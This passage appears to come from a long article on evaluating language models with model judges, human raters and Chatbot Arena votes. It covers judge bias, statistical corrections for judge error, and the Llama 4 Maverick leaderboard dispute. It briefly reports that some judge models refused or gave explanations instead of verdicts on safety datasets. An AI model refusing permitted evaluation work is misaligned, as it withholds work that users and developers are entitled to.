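Naming a text's author can also change a judge's verdict. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post for each of ten titles, then asked all three which post on each title was best. Without author names, Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time. This rose to 60% with correct names and fell to 18% when the researchers labelled Claude's posts "Gemini". Scores for specific qualities, such as coherence, changed by at most 12 percentage points. With only 30 posts the exact figures are unreliable, but a swing of about 40 points on identical text is hard to attribute to chance.

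Those shifts could reflect the models' reputations, since a post did better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini", no matter who had written it. Chae and colleagues therefore left out names and labelled selections of story ingredients "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. The increase was between 0.29 and 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the quality being judged. Most of these judges were 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models still have this bias.

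Unlike the other biases, this one is easy to avoid. Researchers can leave out the models' names, as the MT-Bench prompt does, but they should also check that the responses don't identify the model.

### Judges are better at some tasks than others

A language model judge that often agrees with people on chat questions may not agree with them on other tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. They gave 11 models the same instructions as the human judges, where these were available, and compared the models' verdicts with the human ones. Most tasks required a category or a rating rather than a choice between two responses.

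For tasks with categories, GPT-4o had the joint highest average kappa, at 0.28, but its results varied widely. Its kappa was 0.84 on ordinary examples of following instructions and 0.58 on an adversarial set meant to mislead judges. Gemini 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.29 between the same two sets. GPT-4o's kappa was about zero on medical safety and −0.24, worse than chance, on one set of conversations rated for safety. Some safety results were poor because models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced those responses with random ones.

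The results on instructions are the most encouraging for measuring user intent, since following an instruction is a large part of giving people what they want. But they cover only what the instruction said, so they don't show whether a judge can tell what a user left out. Every model's ratings of how engaging a text was, which also depend on what a reader wants, had a low correlation with people's ratings.

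On tasks with ratings, all 11 models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, possibly because models and non-experts both rely on surface features. If so, a model judge would share some of the weaknesses of the crowd workers who missed errors in confident responses. The models agreed with people less on text written by models than on text written by humans, which makes them less reliable for comparing chatbots. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing a judge against human verdicts on the specific task before using it.

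### What newer judges still get wrong

In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair of responses, far more than most raters get, and checked facts when needed. They recorded which response was better, or a tie, on five criteria, including relevance, which meant completing the user's request. A single annotator judged each pair and another person reviewed the result, so the study did not measure how often two people would have disagreed.

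Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge overall, matched 68.8% of the human verdicts. A baseline that always gave the most common human verdict for each criterion and language would have matched 66.0%. No other judge beat this baseline, including GPT-5 at 65.6%. The comparison is a little harsh on the judges, because annotators called 95% of pairs equal on safety and 72% equal on truthfulness, so always answering "tie" would do well on those criteria. On a measure that gives equal weight to each type of verdict, the nine stronger judges easily beat the baseline, which scored 28.3 compared with Gemini's 49.4.

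The judges mostly failed to recognise ties. Annotators saw no difference in relevance on 43% of pairs, but judges tended to pick a winner anyway. This can make one model appear better when users have no overall preference. Suppose users would call a new model and an old one equal on 40 of 100 requests and split the other 60 evenly, for a win rate of 50%. If the judge agrees on those 60 but decides the other 40 by style, and the new model wins 30 of them, its win rate becomes 60%.

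Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they made many of the same errors. The five best judges came from five different developers, yet they agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) much more than with the annotators (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed, usually because the annotator had called it a tie. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini alone.

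Reading a judge's explanation is not a reliable check either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people 390 of the judges' explanations without the requests or responses and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the original annotator, the explanation supported the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the annotator's 2%. A well-argued explanation shows why the judge might have chosen a response, but a developer needs human verdicts on a sample of the same requests to find out how often the choice was right.

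## HealthBench and the 5W3H studies: who decides what the user needed

The judges in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval saw only a request and the responses, so they had to infer what the user wanted. A developer can avoid this by having people write down, for each request, what a good response should contain, so that the judge only checks whether it is there. In HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote these criteria. In the 5W3H studies of 2026, a model judge instead scored how well each response matched the user's actual intent, and when the prompt was short, the judge had to guess that intent.

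### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to a survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote the rubrics, and a language model checks which criteria a response meets.

Suppose a parent asks, "How much paracetamol can I give my daughter?" without mentioning her age or weight, which the dose depends on. Such a rubric can reward a response that asks for this missing information.

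| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for the child's age or weight | +8 |
| Asks whether she has already had any medicine today | +4 |
| Explains where to find the dose on the packaging | +3 |
| States a dose without knowing her age or weight | −8 |

A response that asks for the girl's age and points to the packaging earns 11 of the 15 available points, or 73%. A response that confidently states a dose and mentions the packaging scores −5. A judge asked only which response was better might well prefer the second, because it looks like a complete answer while the first ends in a question.

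The rubric also makes the judge's job much easier. Two readers who disagree about what the parent wanted should still agree on whether a response asks for the child's age, because they can check the text. A developer can check the judge by having physicians apply the same criteria to a sample of responses. But even a judge that applies every criterion correctly measures only what the physicians thought to include. If they forgot that parents also need to know how to get a toddler to swallow the medicine, no response earns points for explaining it.

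Physicians also decide what a patient *needed*, which can differ from what the patient wanted. Someone with a cold who asks how many antibiotics to take wants a number, but a sensible rubric would reward explaining that antibiotics don't treat colds. Judging by need is probably the better standard in medicine, since patients mostly want to get well and rely on doctors to know how. But a high score then shows agreement with physicians about good care, and is weaker evidence on matters where physicians have no special authority, such as whether the user wanted one line or a full page.

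The survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower, and the models remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context. A worried parent usually reads one response, so a good average doesn't help them much if that response is bad.

### Three ways to write the same request

5W3H is a prompt template with eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much and how it should feel. The idea is that a short request leaves most of these blank, and that filling them in helps the model give users what they want.

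*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) tested 5W3H prompts on 60 invented tasks in Chinese, 20 each in business analysis, technical explanation and travel. Each task had three versions. The first was a short request, such as "Analyze the competitive landscape of China's new energy vehicle market". The second gave the 5W3H details as JSON, a data format that programs read. The third gave the details in ordinary prose, which for the vehicle market task meant asking for a 2,000-word report for senior car executives, with 2024 data and the market shares of the top five brands. Three Chinese models answered every version, producing 540 responses.

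DeepSeek-V3, also one of the three models, scored each response from 1 to 5 for "goal alignment". A 5 meant the audience, purpose, depth and format all matched and the user could use the response immediately. A 3 meant the response completed the task but went in the wrong direction, and a 1 meant it was irrelevant.

| Tasks | Short request | 5W3H in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.82 | 4.50 |
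| Technical | 4.42 | 4.78 |
| Travel | 4.80 | 4.53 |
| All | 4.34 | 4.61 |

The JSON version did worst overall, at 4.09. The prose version was ahead on business and technical tasks but behind on travel. Peng argues that structure helps with ambiguous requests but hinders clear ones. That would make sense, because "analyse the market" could call for anything from five sentences to an investment report, while most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want roughly the same thing.

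### What the judge knew in each condition

The judge saw the same version of the prompt as the model, and its instructions depended on the version. It checked responses to structured prompts against the written details, but for short requests it had to infer the "most likely" intent. In one example from Peng's rubric, a business executive asking about a topic probably wants analysis to act on rather than a general overview. But nothing in the request about electric cars shows that an executive wrote it. A student writing an essay could have typed the same sentence and been happy with an overview, which this judge would mark down.

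So the structured prompts gave the judge information that the short ones lacked, which can raise or lower the score of an identical response. In the Brighton example, "23:40" might get full marks from a judge that sees only the question, but a 2 if the prompt also mentioned the concert. With other requests, the extra details could raise the score by confirming that a response had the right length and audience. Peng attributes the travel result to the judge holding responses to small details that the short request never mentioned.

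The gap between 4.34 and 4.61 therefore combines any improvement in the responses with a change in the judge's scoring criteria. Peng hid the condition labels from the judge, but this achieved little, since the judge could read the prompt and had separate rules for simple and structured ones.

Peng noticed the same problem in the judge's score for how well responses followed the prompt's constraints. All 180 responses to short requests got a perfect 5 because those requests contained no constraints. Peng rightly concludes that this score can't be compared across conditions. But the short requests also had higher averages on task completion, structure, specificity and overall quality, and dropping the constraint score narrows their lead on the combined average only from 0.31 to 0.26 points. Peng treats that lead as spurious and goal alignment as the better guide, although the standard for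 goal alignment also changes with the prompt.

*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) repeated the experiment in English and Japanese, and added a version in which a language model expanded the short request into a full 5W3H prompt. The Chinese figures for the first two versions are essentially the same as in the first study.

| Language | Short request | 5W3H written by hand | 5W3H expanded by AI |
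|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.34 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| English | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Japanese | 4.64 | 4.44 | 4.39 |

In both new languages, the short requests scored higher by a statistically significant margin. This may count against the claim that 5W3H helps models match intent, or it may only show that these scores are hard to compare. Peng acknowledges that the judge inferred the intent in one condition and read it in the others, and suggests that this may have favoured the structured prompts. In English and Japanese, it could just as easily have lowered their scores by giving the judge more to find fault with.

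### A common description for every response

The third study, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), changed the procedure by giving the judge, again DeepSeek-V3, the original task description along with each response. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses, so the judge no longer scored its own. Peng also included two rival templates, CO-STAR and RISEN.

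Short requests averaged 4.46, AI-expanded 5W3H prompts 4.93, and the two rival templates 4.98 each. If the judge used the same description throughout, this is the best evidence in the series that structured prompts help. It gives no reason to prefer 5W3H to the other templates, though Peng points out that scores this close to 5 leave little room for differences. The 5W3H prompts written by hand scored lower than the AI-expanded ones, and in English they averaged 4.25, below the 4.50 for short requests.

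It is unclear whether the judge saw the AI-expanded prompts or only the original one-sentence tasks. In Japanese, GPT-4o did worse with expanded prompts than with short requests, and Peng explains that the judge noted missing data and visual elements "that the prompt explicitly requested". A judge that had only the original task could not have known what the expanded prompt requested. But perhaps the judge only noted that these things were missing, and Peng looked up the prompt.

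If the judge gets one sentence for every condition, it also has to infer the rest of what the user wanted. It may then favor longer, more detailed responses as a safer fit to a vague request, which would help the templates because they ask for detail. In the first two papers, Peng suggests a better design, in which an independent description of the user's intent is written before any of the prompts. The judge would see that description in every condition, so the same response would get the same score whatever prompt produced it. In the Brighton example, the description would mention the concert even when the prompt did not.

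That design would test whether adding details to a prompt brings responses closer to a stated intent, which it probably does. It would be weaker evidence of how well a model infers what people leave out, since a structured prompt removes the need to infer it. Someone also still has to describe the intent, ideally a person who actually has it.

### What fifty users changed

The third study also included 50 people with tasks of their own. Each sent a one-sentence request to the chatbot they normally used, then an AI-expanded 5W3H prompt, then the same prompt after editing it. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 and then to 4.04 on a five-point scale. They also reported needing an average of 1.62 rounds of conversation with 5W3H, compared with 4.05 without it.

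These participants knew what they wanted, which no judge in the experiments did. However, everyone tried the three versions in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the task answered a second and third time. They could also tell which version was supposed to be better. Peng, who founded the company that runs the 5W3H platform they were testing, recruited them through personal networks and social media. An earlier survey of 20 people who already used the platform found a similar drop in follow-up prompts, from 3.33 to 1.13, but relied on their memories.

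The edits may be more informative than the satisfaction scores. Only 16 of the 50 participants left the AI's expansion of their one-sentence request unchanged, while 25 adjusted one or two of the eight headings and nine adjusted three or more. The language model therefore got something wrong, or at least not quite right, for 68% of them. Peng presents the same numbers as a success because 82% needed at most two adjustments, which is fair for a drafting tool. The results are less encouraging for a judge that has to infer the intent behind a short request and gets no corrections.

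### Two tests of judges against people

Two studies from 2026 compared model judges' verdicts with people's and came to opposite conclusions.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three different prompts. Three senior law students and three model judges then rated how thoroughly each analysis covered the steps in the Court's own reasoning. In these ratings, the model judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.41 against 0.09. Each model judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

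They may be right, but the students' scores are too noisy to establish it. Most of the students' ratings were 4s and 5s, so they landed within a point of each other 87% of the time and still had almost no agreement beyond chance. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, averaging three students raises it to about 0.23:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

A judge's correlation with the students' average can't exceed about 0.48, the square root of that reliability, so even a judge that scored every analysis perfectly would have looked mediocre in this test. The best of the three judges reached more than two thirds of that maximum.

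The judges matched the students better on average scores. Both groups ranked the prompt written by a legal expert first, a prompt based on the Court's official guide second and the plain prompt last. The students rated the expert's prompt 0.50 points above the plain one, and the judges rated it 0.52 points above. This isn't strong evidence, because two random rankings of three prompts would match one time in six. Still, a developer comparing two models cares more about the average difference than about any single response.

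*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested judges on conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. Two model judges and two annotators per pair compared 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would have found more satisfying.

| Verdicts counted | Judge and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 59.0% | 47.4% |
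| Only those where both picked a winner | 76.3% | 65.1% |

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues support using the judges because they agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. But as with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a judge can do this without being especially good. Given how often the annotators agreed, a judge that always sided with at least one of them would have reached 73.7% in the top row.

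The "users" in these conversations were also language models, playing people with assigned personalities such as anxious or disagreeable. Nobody was looking for a hotel, so the study shows fairly close agreement between models and annotators about what such a person would like. The judges preferred systems that adapted to the user's personality, even though they scored those systems as slightly less truthful.

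Low agreement among people makes both results hard to interpret. It weakened the judges' correlations in the legal study and gave the judges a low baseline to match in the dialogue study. A developer can't work out from a single agreement figure in either study how far a reported win rate is from the one people would have given.

### Correcting a win rate for judge error

To work that out, the developer needs to know how often the judge errs in each direction. The developer can estimate this from a sample of comparisons that people have also judged, leaving out ties. Of the comparisons that people say the new model won, q₁ is the share that the judge also calls wins. Of those that people say it lost, q₀ is the share that the judge also calls losses.

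The judge reports a win in two situations: when it recognises a real win, and when it mistakes a loss for a win. If people would give the new model a win rate of w, the win rate that the judge reports is, on average,

$$\text{observed} = w\,q_1 + (1 - w)(1 - q_0)$$

Solving for w gives the corrected win rate:

$$w = \frac{\text{observed} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be above 1, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

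If the judge correctly labels 85% of wins and 70% of losses, and reports a win rate of 60%, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or about 54.5%. For example, if the new model really won 545 of 1,000 comparisons, the judge would correctly label about 464 wins and mislabel about 136 of the 455 losses as wins, for a total of 600, which matches the reported 60%.

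This judge is biased towards the new model, perhaps because it rates longer responses higher. It would report a 57.5% win rate for a new model that was exactly as good as the old one. OpenAI reported about the same figure for GPT-4.5 in two of its three categories, although it used human testers. The judge overstates win rates below two thirds and understates those above, because when a model wins most comparisons, there are many wins to mistake for losses and few losses to mistake for wins.

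### The uncertainty in the labelled sample

The correction is only as good as the estimates of q₁ and q₀, which come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + w^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here p is the observed win rate over n comparisons, and people have labelled m₁ wins and m₀ losses. The first term in the brackets is the usual sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. The factor in front magnifies all three. With q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.70, it multiplies the variance by 3.3.

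Suppose the judge made 1,000 comparisons and people labelled another 200, half of them wins. The uncorrected result is 60%, give or take 3 points, which looks like a clear win. The corrected result is 54.5%, give or take about 12 points, so it could be anything from 43% to 66%. Running the judge on a million more comparisons would remove the uncertainty from the judge's sample but leave a margin of about 10 points.

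The developer might do better to ignore the judge. The 200 human labels alone would estimate the win rate to within about 7 points, if they come from a random sample of the comparisons. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge recognises wins and losses equally well, it has to be right at least 85% of the time for its corrected estimate to beat the labels alone. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

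In their tests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the Arena votes as labels, the correction did reduce the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. Those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to confirm a lead like GPT-4.5's. The uncorrected figure would have seemed more precise than it was.

### Error rates differ between models

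Lee and colleagues' method lets a developer measure q₁ and q₀ once and reuse them for every new model if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is really better, not on which model wrote it. They consider this plausible when the judge and its prompt stay the same. But a response's length, style and resemblance to the judge's own model family also affect judgments, and these change from one model to the next.

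Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much judges' error rates vary. Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave to exam questions with known answers. Fiedler summarised each judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
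|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In maths, one set of error rates might be just adequate for both models. In biology, both judges could tell Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones moderately well but were barely better than chance on Gemma's. In one case, using a single set of error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

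The same thing can happen with win rates. Suppose a developer measured q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.70 on last year's model, but the new model's style biases the judge further in its favour, so that the judge now correctly identifies only 60% of its losses. If the new model is no better than its rival, its true win rate is 50%, but the measured rate will be 62.5%. Correcting this with last year's error rates gives 59%. The outdated q₀ adds 5 points to the measured rate, and dividing by J, here 0.55, increases that error to 9 points. The developer could have detected the problem with labels from comparisons between these two models.

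### Prediction-powered inference

If a developer has to label new comparisons anyway, prediction-powered inference is usually a better way to use them. It starts from the judge's win rate on all the comparisons and adjusts it by the average difference between people's labels and the judge's on a random sample. Suppose the new model's win rate is 60% across all comparisons, according to the judge. On a random sample of 200 labelled comparisons, its win rate is 53% by people's labels and 58.5% by the judge's. The judge's figure is 5.5 points too high on that sample, so the adjusted estimate is 60 − 5.5 = 54.5%.

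A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, which determines how much to rely on the judge:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{people's rate}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate}_{\text{all}} - \text{judge's rate}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a bad judge gets little weight and, with enough labels, does little harm.

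With unlimited judge verdicts, the best choice of λ reduces the variance of the human labels by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.31, so 200 labels give as much precision as about 291 would without the judge. The margin shrinks from 7 points to just under 6. With the same labels, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a margin of 10 points because it uses them only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the win rate directly.

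The older formula has the advantage of still working when the labelled sample contains a different mix of wins and losses from the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs representative labelled comparisons, but a developer who can draw them at random from the comparisons being reported has little reason to use anything else. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ kept its intervals close to their stated accuracy as the judge got worse.

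### How many labels a judge can save

Turning 200 labels into 291 is a useful but modest gain. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. A company testing its newest model is usually in this position, since no better model may exist to act as judge.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability b. The judge answers the same questions, is also right with probability b, and marks the model correct whenever their answers match. If their mistakes are independent, the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the truth is

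$$\rho^2 = \frac{(2b-1)^2}{2\,[\,b^2 + (1-b)^2\,]}$$

The numerator equals b² + (1 − b)² − 2b(1 − b), which is never larger than the expression in square brackets. So ρ² can't exceed one half, and 200 labels can never be worth more than 400. When the judge and the model are both right 80% of the time, 200 labels are worth only about 272. The gain is limited because when their answers differ, each is equally likely to be the one that is wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will also mark shared errors as correct, and the gain will be smaller still.

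### Whose verdict the correction recovers

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. They estimate the win rate that the labellers, whether physicians, law students or crowd workers, would have given if they had judged every comparison. If the labellers all misread a request and the judge makes the same error, the correction will not remove it.

In principle, the same formula could also estimate users' preferences from the labellers' verdicts. Suppose labellers recognise 90% of the cases in which the user would have preferred the new model, and 80% of those in which the user would have preferred the old one. A win rate of 54.5% among labellers then corresponds to (0.545 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or about 49% among users, so the new model no longer leads. A developer could estimate the two recognition rates only by asking the people who wrote the requests, not by collecting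 more labels from strangers.

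## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: votes by people who wrote the prompts

On Chatbot Arena, people vote on responses to prompts they wrote themselves. The research organisation LMSYS launched the website in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and receives responses from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, calling a tie or marking both responses as bad. Only then does the site reveal which models they were.

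A visitor who has just asked about the last train to Brighton knows about the concert, so they don't have to guess what the user wanted, as a paid rater does. Seeing two responses also helps the visitor notice omissions. If one gives "23:40" and the other includes the 00:16, the visitor learns that the first left out a later train.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the Arena, reports that GPT-4.5 reached the top of the leaderboard five days after its release. The model had lost Karpathy's poll on four of five prompts, but the Arena result is better evidence because visitors wrote their own prompts.

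### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two strengths. With ratings R on the Arena's scale,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A gap of 400 points between two models means the higher-rated one has 10 to 1 odds of winning, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. Adding gaps multiplies the odds. If A beats B at 2 to 1 (120 points) and B beats C at 3 to 1 (191 points), A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no one has voted on A against C.

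In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena's main table with 1526 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1507, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. The gap of 19 points gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-19/400}} \approx 0.527$$

so Carbon should win about 53% of the votes in which the visitor picks a winner. Even the model in 28th place was only 44 points behind Carbon, which corresponds to 56%. For comparison, the 57% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o corresponds to 49 points. A headline about first place can therefore describe a difference that most users would never notice.

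Ratings also have a sampling error. When a model faces opponents of about its own strength, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points for n votes (347 is 2 × 400/ln 10). Carbon's 4,273 votes give a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval of about ±10, which matches the Arena's published interval. This assumes the votes are independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that its Arena data doesn't identify the voters and that one person may have voted many times, so the real margins are probably somewhat wider.

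### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised its performance for the price, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (The Arena's scale comes from Elo, the chess rating system.) That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't think Maverick was better than models ranked below it.

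Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in the Arena but released a different version to the public. *Llama 4*, a newsletter post from Interconnects, reports that many people had found Llama 4 drastically different on the Arena than on other services, and calls the wording of Meta's announcement "sneaky".

The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, responses and votes. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that its responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators wrote that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human judges, and they promised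 to add the public version to the Arena and update their rules.

The public version ranked much lower, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from the previous year, according to AI News. Meta replied that it often explores several variants and had optimised the higher-scoring one "for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds in Meta's defence that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta hadn't told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

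The votes were probably sound. People preferred the experimental version's responses to prompts they had written themselves, which is decent evidence that it gave them what they wanted from a short chat. Meta's mistake was using those votes to promote a different model.

### How private testing inflates a score

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit covering 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. By collecting random battles from January to March 2025, they found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main Arena before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including image tasks. Google had tested ten. A developer could see each variant's score, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

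The operators first responded that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, which is that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. The same problem arises when a developer chooses which examples to print in an announcement.

If the variants are equally strong, their scores differ only by random error, and the developer picks the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 27 normally distributed errors averages about two standard errors. With 1,200 votes per variant, the standard error is 10 points, so the chosen variant scores about 20 points above its true strength on average.

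| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Apparent win rate against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% |
| 2 | 6 points | 50.8% |
| 10 | 15 points | 52.2% |
| 27 | 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 | 22 points | 53.2% |

The effect on the win rate is small, but scores on the leaderboard are close together. In the November 2026 table, 20 extra points would have moved a new model from tenth place to third.

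Singh and colleagues also tested this on the Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. With margins of about 21 points on each score, identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But noise alone is enough for a developer to get a flattering score by submitting several copies.

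Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes. When variants really differ, private testing finds a better model for the Arena's visitors but also overstates how good that model is.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the body of the paper. LMArena objects that such a simulation's result depends on how much the variants' scores are assumed to vary, and that the paper's assumption was arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is more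 believable for variants of equal strength.

LMArena also argues that the inflation vanishes as new votes arrive. If the Arena combines 1,200 test votes with 10,800 votes on the same model after its release, an excess of 20 points shrinks to 2. But the launch publicity is over by the time those later votes have come in. At the time, the operators announced a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a launch score could consist largely of the votes the developer had used to pick that variant.

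New votes also don't remove an advantage gained by tailoring a model to the Arena. LMArena says that any substantial gain has to come from real improvements to the model, which is true if "improvement" means anything that wins more Arena votes. The experimental Maverick had improved in that sense. Its advantage over the public version probably wasn't mostly luck, since the two were different models and the experimental one had a distinctive style.

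### Unequal access to visitors and their prompts

Singh and colleagues say the Arena had an unstated policy that let a few favoured companies test many variants. LMArena replies that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. It says large companies submit more because they build more models. Even if the policy is open to everyone, it can still mostly help those with many models to test. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic labs.

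"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Chatbot Arena's operators say they show the best models more often, regardless of who made them, because visitors prefer it. Showing some models more often needn't bias the ratings, since the calculation can give more weight to pairs that rarely meet, but the models shown less often have wider margins of error.

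It also gives some companies more data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to proprietary models and only 8.9% to fully open-source ones. LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles. These figures hardly conflict, because LMArena's count of open models includes those whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama. Singh and colleagues put those models in a separate category, which received 29.7% of the data. Adding that to the 8.9% for fully open-source models gives 38.6%.

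To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other material. Raising the Arena's share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, but helped little on other tasks. ArenaHard uses a model to judge responses to a fixed set of 500 prompts, and LMArena objects that no visitor voted on any of these responses. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on one will improve equally on the other.

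Training on real prompts is a sensible way to learn what people want, but the model may learn mainly what the Arena's visitors want. Its score would then overstate how well it would serve anyone else.

Singh and colleagues' last complaint was about retired models. They counted 205 public models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on old opponents and prompts, so it may not be comparable with that of a model added later. The operators agreed to mark retired models more clearly and now keep a public list.

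### Who votes, and on what

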